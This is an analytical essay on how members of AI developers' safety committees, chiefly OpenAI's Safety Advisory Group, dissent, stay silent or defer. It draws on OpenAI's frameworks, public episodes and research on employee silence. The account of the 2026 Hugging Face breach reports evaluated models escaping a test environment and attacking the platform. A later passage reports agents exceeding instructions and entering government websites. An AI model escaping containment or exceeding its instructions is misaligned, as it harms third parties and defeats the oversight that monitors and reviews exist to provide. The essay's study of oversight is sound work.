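# Dissent and deference in AI developers' internal safety and review committees

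## The committees that review safety at AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and someone then has to judge from the results whether a model is safe enough. At some developers, a standing safety committee takes part in that judgement. A safety committee reviews a model's risks and advises or decides on its training, internal use or release. Some committees can make the decision themselves, while advisory committees make recommendations that someone else may accept or reject.

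A committee improves on a single executive's judgement only if its members tell each other what they see. Dissent is disagreement stated to the people making the decision, so complaining to a colleague afterwards does not count. Silence is withholding a doubt or a relevant fact that one could state. Deference is adopting another's judgement in place of one's own because of their knowledge or rank. Deferring to knowledge can be sensible, as when a biologist leaves a question about software flaws to the security specialist, but it is hard to distinguish from deferring to rank when the specialist is also the boss.

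No published study appears to have observed one of these committees in session, so any claim about how their members behave relies on research into other groups and on what companies and their former staff have made public. The formal rules are easiest to establish. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an outsider can follow them from the first test to the final decision.

### OpenAI's decision path

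OpenAI (2023) set up its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023 with the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for catastrophic risks. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's capacity to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly worsens an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a danger with no ready precedent and needs safeguards during development.

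Before a deployment, staff outside the committee run automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous ability, with a warning score set in advance. They send the results to the SAG, a group of OpenAI leaders from different functions, in a Capabilities Report that includes any observations that affect how to interpret them. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study by an outside party. Its members therefore see much of the evidence as others have compiled it, and they may never learn of a concern that a tester keeps out of the report.

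When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, the remaining risk, and any notable limits to the information. The SAG weighs all this against what other companies' models already make possible. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI says the SAG will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable advice, but it means that a member who thinks the whole launch should wait is arguing for the most disruptive option available.

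OpenAI's rules also allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the other company.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG's participation; in OpenAI's wording, the group has no ability to "filibuster". Within the SAG, the chair makes any necessary final decisions, and the framework contains no rule about voting. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership therefore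 chooses its own advisers, which is a reason to look for deference, though the arrangement alone does not cause it.

The SAG mostly advises, but it also makes some decisions itself. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which are written accounts of how an ability could lead to severe harm and the basis for the company's thresholds. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model. These decisions are early and rather technical, and an unvoiced doubt at this stage could matter more than one at the end, because a model outside the framework skips the later steps. The SAG also has a fast track for urgent risks, in which it processes a report quickly and the chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response. This presumably gives members less time to work out what they think.

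The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the executives. According to OpenAI (2025), it was formed in May 2024. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026 (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can see the process, review decisions and require reports from leadership. The Board may reverse a decision, including a decision to release a model, or order a different course.

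The framework gives the power to reverse leadership's decisions to the Board, while the committee that follows the evidence most closely reviews those decisions and asks questions. The framework's decision-making rules don't require directors to approve a release beforehand, so leadership's decision stands if they say nothing. A director with doubts therefore has to raise the issue, whereas a rule of prior approval would require executives to seek the directors' consent.

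In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while stating that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Under the new framework, the company writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, oversee the risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the new framework go to them and to the SSC. The document refers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

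| Body | Advises or decides | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Advises on thresholds, safeguards and release; decides unclear cases of coverage and approves threat models | OpenAI Leadership; employees may request a summary |
| OpenAI Leadership (chief executive or designee) | Decides, and accepts the remaining risk | The SSC, which can require reports |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Oversees and reviews | The Board, of which it is a committee |
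| The Board | Can reverse a decision or order a new course | OpenAI Leadership |
| Directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Oversee risk for EU purposes | No recipient named |

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of its scaling policy, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. OpenAI has borrowed from its competitors' policies. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, it says that its two reports parallel Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which abilities to track. Developers with similar reports may still have different committees, though. At OpenAI, the decision-maker appoints the SAG's members and may proceed without them, but we can't infer from this who has the last word at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta.

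### Changes after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where much of the AI field shares its models. OpenAI promised to take its review of the incident to both the SSC and the SAG. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was already under way.

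OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by late November 2026. When it formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it used the existing framework and linked to its April 2025 announcement, although it had written in that framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. The 2025 rules also require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, the company described a partial halt. It paused one kind of training for two weeks for models it meant to deploy, put its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many Astra workloads while others continued under stricter security. OpenAI may have specified the safeguards by then, in which case it did not breach the rule. It has not disclosed which body made that judgement or whether anybody on the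 SAG disputed it.

OpenAI's review practice has changed more than its written framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews the relevant reports for every deployment in scope. The word "may" could be loose drafting in a blog post, or it could mean that there are too many new reviews for the SAG to see them all. In that case, someone outside the SAG chooses which cases it sees.

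On-call staff at OpenAI now have some of the power to pause training and testing. Since August, an automated monitor has watched training runs and tests in which the most capable models use tools. If it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to pause, whereas at the board level a release goes ahead unless someone objects successfully.

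The people who supply the SAG's evidence have also moved, though accounts differ on how much. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. In an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two sides more or less agree on this arrangement but disagree about whether it still leaves a team.

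There is a decent case for placing analysts beside the engineers. They may notice more there, and warnings can pile up unread in a central risk office, as the same article observes. The drawback is that, in The Next Web's interpretation, senior people inside the teams that ship the product now make the judgement. Whether this makes it easier or harder to speak candidly probably depends on who assesses the analysts' performance, which OpenAI has not described.

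### Two episodes from practice

There is little public evidence about actual reviews. The two best-known episodes are an alleged attempt to bypass a review and a company's decision to stop a release.

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed models before release. Former OpenAI directors have claimed that some releases bypassed it, including the deployment of GPT-4 in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that this deployment was among the red flags that led the non-profit board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was reinstated a few days later.

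Sworn testimony followed in the spring of 2026, when Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman came to trial in Oakland. Courthouse News reported that two former directors and an employee described raising concerns about the company's safety processes. The most specific statement came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Drawing on press reports, Dupré (2026) writes in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, but that the lawyers had not done so. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

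Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, who replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. Schizer was answering a hypothetical and took Molo's facts as given. Murati's reported testimony supports the narrower claim that Altman gave her a false reason why the model could skip review, but it does not establish that the model did skip it.

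OpenAI's reported response addressed the lawsuit as a whole. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, the company argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor of his own firm, xAI. That may be true, but it does not rebut Murati's statement. She has her own reasons to be critical, since she testified that Altman had undermined her and she now runs another AI company, but she was also under oath. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited her testimony, along with that of the former directors Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, when they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination.

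Even if the worst version is correct, it would be evidence about the Board's access to cases, since a board can't object to or approve a case it never receives. An attempt to avoid the Board could suggest that its members had a reputation for objecting, or merely that they were slow. The testimony fits both explanations, and neither shows what happened in the Board's meetings when it did review a model.

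In the more recent episode, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) attributes the delay to concerns voiced by the company's own researchers. Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to balance its increased persistence in completing tasks against unauthorized behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and in some cases entered government websites. In its November statement, OpenAI cites the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its standards.

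This is real evidence that internal concerns can change a decision, even at a company with strong commercial reasons to ship. It is weaker evidence about the committees, because neither Jain's published remarks nor the November statement attributes the decision to the SAG or the SSC. The same announcement could have followed from at least three different processes. The SAG may have recommended delay unanimously because the test results were too clear to dispute. One member may have held out against the rest and prevailed. Or leadership may have decided first and the committee agreed afterwards, in which case even a cautious outcome would be an instance of deference.

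The timing also makes it harder to generalise. OpenAI shelved the model in the same month that Altman called for the industry to slow down, and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A researcher who objected that week was pushing in the direction the company was already moving. An objection raised in a quieter month, with a competitor about to launch, would be more telling, but no comparable public example exists.

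### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI does not publish minutes or voting records from SAG or SSC meetings, or a list of the SAG's members. Some directors on the SSC are publicly known, but most of the people who take part in these reviews are not, so outsiders cannot tell who reviewed a given model or how long they had served.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the SAG and the group's "decision and reasoning". Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations through a separate channel. For major deployments, the company also publishes its reasoning, which it may redact. But the framework does not require anyone to record that a member disagreed, or that several had doubts and dropped them. Even the complete file might therefore suggest that the committee was unanimous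 when some members had doubts.

Outsiders have sometimes been unable to learn whether a committee had reached a finding. After the July breach, two advocates told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have met the Critical standard on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework. One asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The company did not respond to Fortune's specific questions about the models.

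In November OpenAI admitted four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as embedded assessors. They are the most likely source of better evidence, but the terms of their access are narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

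*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo may publish what it learns from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined. These are meaningful protections for a technical audit, which is the assessors' task. Apollo, for example, will examine whether a model could covertly work against its developer and whether the safeguards would catch it. The assessors' brief does not cover how the SAG discusses such a finding. Apollo would struggle to publish an employee's remark that nobody in the meeting wanted to speak first, since it could hardly verify the remark and would need OpenAI to attest to it.

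It is not entirely clear which bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and a "Mission Advisory Council", telling all three that they were responsible for overseeing safety. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, does not explain what the Mission Advisory Council does, and neither of OpenAI's two frameworks mentions it.

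## Why a member with doubts keeps quiet

Suppose a safety committee hears that a new model has stayed below the danger threshold in its biology tests. The chair asks for objections and nobody raises any. One member has read the results and agrees with them. Another thinks the tests were too easy but assumes that the biologist who designed them knows better. The newest member has the same worry but keeps it to himself because the chair has a say in whether he stays. The member from the security team thinks executives have already fixed the launch date, so he sees no point in arguing.

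The minutes would show a unanimous committee, although three of its four members had something to add. Getting them to speak up would require knowing why each kept quiet. A promise of protection might be enough for the newest member, but it would do little for his colleague from security, who isn't afraid of anyone and expects to lose. The member who trusted the biologist may have been right to do so, which makes her the hardest of the three to advise.

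### Motives for silence

*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) provides a widely used classification of these motives. In acquiescent silence, a person has given up trying to affect the outcome. In defensive silence, a person withholds something out of fear, for self-protection. Prosocial silence protects somebody else, as when a reviewer doesn't mention a colleague's sloppy test because the colleague is already in trouble.

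This scheme leaves out deference, because a member who has come to accept the biologist's view is no longer withholding an opinion. She may still be withholding the fact that the tests looked too easy to her. Her deference doesn't help the rest of the committee, but that evidence could, and she can report it while still deferring on the decision.

The classification is theoretical and rests on no new data. Van Dyne and colleagues expect observers to misread people's motives for silence more often than their motives for speaking. A chair might therefore take a member's silence for agreement when the member has given up, and see no reason to ask again.

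Silence can also spread through a whole organisation. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) models how staff come to withhold information about problems on a large scale. In this model, they keep doing so because they share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it makes no difference. Either belief can silence a committee member before anyone else has spoken. NYU Stern's summary of the idea, *Sounds of Silence*, cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

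Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, went on to ask people for their reasons. They interviewed 40 full-time employees from fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, all of them part-time business students at one American university. Thirty-four could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They could give several reasons:

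| What people feared or expected | Share of the 40 who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damage to relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| No effect from speaking | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |

Almost a third (32.5%) also mentioned their own lack of experience, tenure or rank. The participants had volunteered for a study about speaking up at work, so the proportion who had kept quiet is weak evidence about employees in general. Their reasons are more informative. Fewer people mentioned retaliation than being labelled or straining relationships. A company can promise not to dismiss an objector, but it can hardly forbid her colleagues from labelling her or disliking working with her.

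Some of the withheld concerns resemble those a safety review is supposed to catch. Thirty-five per cent of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet about how their organisation worked or performed. A man at a non-profit told them, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

### The choice as a rule

One can put most of these motives into a single rule. A member speaks if:

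**chance of changing the decision × benefit of the change > chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty**

Milliken and colleagues likewise compare the choice to a calculation of expected utility, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability. Fear and futility belong on opposite sides of the inequality. Fear raises the chance or cost of a penalty, on the right, while futility lowers the chance of changing the decision, on the left. Deference acts on the benefit, because a member who thinks that the expert is probably correct expects less good to come from overruling her. Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see:

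| The member's state of mind | Chance of changing the decision | Benefit | Chance of a penalty | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a doubt and little fear | 5% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 5 > 4: speaks |
| Afraid | 5% | 100 | 30% | 20 | 5 < 6: silent |
| Thinks it is nearly useless | 3% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 3 < 4: silent |
| Defers to an expert | 5% | 70 | 20% | 20 | 3.5 < 4: silent |
| Agrees with the decision | 5% | 0 | 20% | 20 | 0 < 4: silent |

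The remedies can partly substitute for one another. If the frightened member comes to believe that the chance of a penalty is 15%, the comparison becomes 5 against 3 and he speaks. He would also speak if the penalty stayed the same and a more attentive chair raised his chance of success to 7%. But a member who sees no chance of success, such as the security specialist who thinks the launch date is fixed, has no reason to object however well he is protected.

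Members of an advisory body have a particular reason to expect little from objecting, because they must persuade first the committee and then whoever makes the decision. A member with a 40% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second has only a 20% chance overall. Some field evidence suggests that the listener's power matters. Burris (2022), in *Agency to Implement Voice*, reasoned that people speak up partly to get a problem fixed, and found that the listener's rank and competence affected whether people who spoke up also performed better. Because this finding concerns job performance, it supports the argument about committees only indirectly.

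The rule also makes silence hard to explain when the stakes are high. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, and if a member gave those deaths anything like their full weight, even a tiny chance of preventing them should outweigh an awkward month at work. Members may keep quiet partly because their doubts seldom take that form. A reviewer is more likely to think that a test was a bit easy than that a release will kill people, and an easy test would lead to deaths only through a long and uncertain chain of events. Self-interest is another reason, since the member bears the penalty while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

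A member may also keep quiet to preserve her credibility. Milliken and colleagues speculate that once someone has a label such as "troublemaker", colleagues take her less seriously, leave her out of discussions and cooperate with her less, until she can no longer do her job well. On a committee that reviews model after model, getting such a label over one model would therefore reduce a member's chance of winning arguments about later ones. She might sensibly save her objections for the worst cases, but if every member does so, the committee never hears about the moderately serious ones.

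A single inequality is a limited description of people because it treats speaking and withholding as two ends of one choice. Van Dyne and colleagues argued that they are not simple opposites. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), supports them, reporting an average correlation of only about −0.15 between how much people speak up and how much they withhold. The belief that one can have an impact was more closely related to speaking up. Psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without punishment or humiliation, was more closely related to withholding less.

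This fits the idea that futility and fear are different problems with different solutions. It also means that a member who speaks often may still be withholding her most important doubt. The rule describes what someone does with one doubt at one moment, and a member can easily have five doubts and mention only the three that are safest to raise.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

A member with only a few seconds to speak before the chair moves to the next item probably doesn't calculate whether it is worth the risk. Milliken and colleagues point out that treating the decision as a calculation also leaves out emotion. A frightened person more readily recalls stories that confirm the fear, and so may overestimate the danger.

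In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) proposed that people hold taken-for-granted beliefs, which they call implicit voice theories, about when and why it is risky or inappropriate to speak up at work. In interviews at a large corporation, they found such beliefs behind people's reluctance to offer even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then used a survey to see whether people outside that group held these beliefs too. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs, and people's answers helped predict silence at work even after accounting for other measures.

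*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's short notes on an article, lists five beliefs that keep people from speaking up. People assume that the boss identifies with the practice they want to criticise. They think they need solid data or a solution before they speak. They also believe that they should not bypass the boss or embarrass him or her, and they expect speaking up to harm them.

The demand for solid data could be especially harmful on a safety committee. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deeper investigation when test results leave a question open, but someone has to voice a half-formed suspicion first. A member who waits for proof before speaking may be waiting for evidence that only the investigation could produce.

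These beliefs are hard to correct because a member who never questions the chair in front of others never finds out how the chair would have reacted. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes such beliefs as rules that employees internalise from their dealings with authority over time, so a new member's beliefs about the chair could come from a previous employer. Written guarantees may not help much at first. *‘Be a Model, Not a Critic’*, which draws on Detert and Edmondson's work, reports that employees typically rely on their own implicit rules rather than on formal systems when they decide whether to speak.

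Employees deciding whether to speak up also consider leaders above their immediate boss. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews in four units of a large American technology firm. They chose the units in pairs that had scored high and low on a company survey about speaking up. When interviewees explained their beliefs about speaking up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their direct boss. A friendly committee chair may therefore not be enough to get members to voice doubts if they are thinking about the executives who appointed them.

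Much of this evidence calls for caution because it comes from interviews and surveys in which people describe themselves. Those who think speaking up is dangerous may remember themselves as quieter than they were. Asking their supervisors would be an imperfect check, since supervisors can't count objections they never heard.

### When deferring is justified

The member who thought the biology tests were too easy deferred because she trusted the biologist's judgement more than her own. Whether that was wise depends on how good each person's judgement is and on how many other people had the same doubt.

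Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time on questions of this kind, and each colleague, judging independently, is right 65% of the time. One way to combine their opinions is to weight each by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The expert's opinion then has a weight of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and a colleague's has a weight of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. The weights of independent opinions on the same side are added together. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the side with the larger total is more likely to be right.

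| Colleagues who doubt the expert | Their combined weight | The expert's weight | Chance that the expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.39 | 68% |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 54% |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.39 | 38% |

One or two doubters should accept that the expert is probably right, but three together outweigh her. However, the three may not know about each other. Each sees only her own doubt and the expert's confidence, correctly concludes that the expert has a 68% chance of being right, and says nothing. The chair hears only from the expert and assumes 80%. Given the expert's view and all three doubts, the chance is 38%, but nobody on the committee has enough information to work that out.

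On a committee of one expert and three such colleagues, all three would disagree with the expert in only about 9% of decisions. Hearing their doubts would raise the committee's accuracy just from 80% to 82%. But the whole gain comes from those decisions, in which the expert is wrong 62% of the time, and a safety committee exists largely to catch such cases.

The member can voice her doubt and still defer, by telling the committee that the tests looked easy to her but that she would go with the biologist's view. Her colleagues then have her evidence, and the decision still benefits from her modesty. She does have to speak even when she expects to be wrong, which may be hard for someone who worries about looking foolish.

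The arithmetic depends on generous assumptions. A colleague who independently agrees with the expert cancels out a doubter, so on a larger committee the doubters need to outnumber such colleagues by three. If the three doubters read the same summary, they may share one mistake, and their combined weight is less than 1.86. This is a concern at OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group sees much of its evidence in reports that others have compiled. The expert's 80% also applies only to her own subject. Colleagues have no special reason to defer to a biologist, however senior, on whether a safeguard would stop a determined hacker.

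Most importantly, the weights show who is more likely to be right, not what the committee should do. Even with a single doubter, the expert has a 32% chance of being wrong. If she has declared a model safe, few people would want to release it on those odds. When a mistaken approval would do far more harm than an unnecessary delay, the committee has reason to act on doubts well before they outweigh the expert's judgment, and even more reason to collect them.

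### What AI workers have reported

In interviews, AI workers have described fear, deference and a sense that speaking up is futile, but few of them sat on a safety committee. Many worked on AI ethics, where the usual concerns are bias, privacy and fairness. Their experience is relevant because they too had to raise problems with people who wanted to launch a product.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of public talks, conferences and webinars. Many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded.

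The interviewees described objecting as a personal risk. One, whom the study calls Sam, said it was risky to argue loudly for "more brakes" because the process made no provision for it. Another, Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one who found a serious problem near a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he did.

Others had reasons to expect that raising a concern would fail. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team when it got in the way of a launch. An intern had to look for proof that leaving a problem alone would cost the company more money than fixing it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Such a standard of proof pushes the chance of changing a decision towards zero, even if every manager is friendly.

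Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics teams, who said that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and that ethical issues rarely came up. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms in his area for racial bias. He may have been sincere, because a company where nobody mentioned problems would have looked to him much like one that had none.

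Only a small minority of interviewees described a formal process in which an early assessment could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval, and they usually liked it. This is mildly encouraging, since a required review makes raising problems part of somebody's job. The sample may exaggerate the danger of objecting if people with a grievance were keener to talk, or understate it if the most frightened people declined to be interviewed.

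Campaigners who want AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies interviewed current and former staff at leading AI developers, and found that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One expected to face subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for making an official report. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked, and that kind of discomfort keeps people from finding out whether their fears are justified. The campaigners have a cause to promote, and their announcement doesn't say how many people they interviewed or how they chose them. The interviews show that such worries exist at these companies, but not how common they are.

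Some doubts disappear before they reach a committee. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it. Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find its faults, while a "blue team" defends it. One tester recalled his boss hinting that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another said that after his team paused the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, angry leaders ordered the attacks to stop. These testers worked in very different settings from OpenAI's advisers. But any committee that relies on test reports may be discussing results that somebody has already softened, even if its members speak candidly.

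*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can leave ethical oversight with its formal structures but little influence. If so, a member who keeps quiet because they expect to lose may be judging the situation accurately. However, the study relies on public documents that a single researcher coded, with no interviews, surveys or internal records, so it can't show what anyone on a review committee thought or withheld. Frimpong also selected companies that already had documented disputes or controversies, so it is unsurprising that all four showed signs of tension.

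The study closest to a committee's discussions used a card game. For *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 people in four existing teams. Three of the teams, with 12 members in total, came from two companies, and the fourth was a group of four activists. Each team played *What Could Go Wrong?* for 90 minutes, matching a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or locusts, and discussing the possible harm. All but one of the players then gave individual interviews in which they compared the game with their usual discussions. The researchers wanted to know what affected people's "license to critique", their sense that they may raise concerns beyond those on an official list.

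The company staff described each motive. One participant found the game more comfortable because nothing he discussed there would affect his pay. Another said they would not have mentioned worker exploitation if managers had been in the room. A third recalled that a colleague's warning about the climate impact of language models had fallen on "deaf ears" because staff had instructions to use the models. After being told she was too negative, one woman had begun to save her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about.

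A woman without an engineering background also described deference, explaining that she might not contradict a colleague because "he's an engineer, and he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". His training may be a good reason to trust him on a technical question. His twenty years at the company are a weaker reason, and neither may count for much on an ethical question. She probably could not have said how much of her hesitation was respect for his knowledge and how much respect for his seniority.

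Another participant said that ethical issues were not his job because a specialist committee and a member of his team dealt with them. This division of labour is reasonable unless the committee assumes that anyone close to the product would have reported a problem.

One of the four teams that Widder and colleagues studied does ethical reviews of its company's products, which makes it the closest to a safety committee. Its three members played the game with their manager present and reported little or no self-censorship. One credited their past experience on a formal ethics team, where she regarded everyone as a peer. Three people are too few to establish much, but their accounts suggest that a manager's presence doesn't always silence people.

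Yet the same team had a sense of what did not belong in a review. One participant thought a concern should be significant enough before she started a conversation about it. Someone on the team also said that dystopian scenarios from fiction would probably stay out of an Ethical Impact Assessment because they would not be "applicable". Leaving out science fiction may be sensible, but people who drop a concern because it seems out of scope don't feel afraid or resigned, and they may not notice that they have withheld anything. If a company asked its safety committee members whether they felt free to speak, they could all honestly say yes, and the company could still miss those concerns.

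## How private doubts can end in unanimous approval

Fear, futility and deference can each silence a single member. Doubts can also go unheard because of how members talk to each other, even if nobody is frightened or has given up. In an information cascade, later speakers follow earlier ones instead of sharing their own evidence. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately doubt a decision but each believes the others support it. Members may also fail to mention facts that only one of them knows, and then nobody may know enough to have a serious doubt.

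### Following the earlier speakers

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a mathematical model of people who copy each other even though they care only about making the right choice. One example is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper she is reviewing. She can't judge its quality perfectly, so the earlier rejection should make her more likely to reject it too. A cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow her predecessors, whatever her own information suggests.

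Suppose five committee members have to judge an AI model that is in fact unsafe. Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Ewa start out thinking it equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each then sees separate evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. They state their positions in alphabetical order, and each weighs their own evidence together with what they can infer from earlier positions. Anyone who still finds safe and unsafe equally likely tosses a coin.

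Ana has only her own evidence. It misleads her 30% of the time, and then she approves.

Ben can tell from Ana's approval that her evidence was favourable. If his is favourable too, which happens 30% of the time, he approves. If his is unfavourable, it cancels hers, and he decides by tossing a coin. The chance that he approves after she does is therefore 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65%, and the chance that both approve is 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5%.

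Carla now approves even if her own evidence is unfavourable. That evidence exactly cancels Ana's, which leaves only Ben's approval to consider. After an approval from Ana, Ben would approve 85% of the time if the model were safe and 65% of the time if it were unsafe. Carla therefore puts the odds of safety at 85 to 65, a probability of about 57%. Dev and Ewa learn nothing from her approval, because she would have given it whatever she had seen, so they are in the same position as she was and also approve. The chance that all five approve the unsafe model is still 19.5%.

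A majority can also approve after an early disagreement. Ana and Ben disagree 21% of the time. When they do, their positions cancel out, and Carla is in the same situation Ana was in at the start.

| How a majority comes to approve | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben approve, and the rest follow | 0.30 × 0.65 | 19.5% |
| Ana and Ben split, Carla and Dev approve, and Ewa follows | 0.21 × 0.195 | 4.1% |
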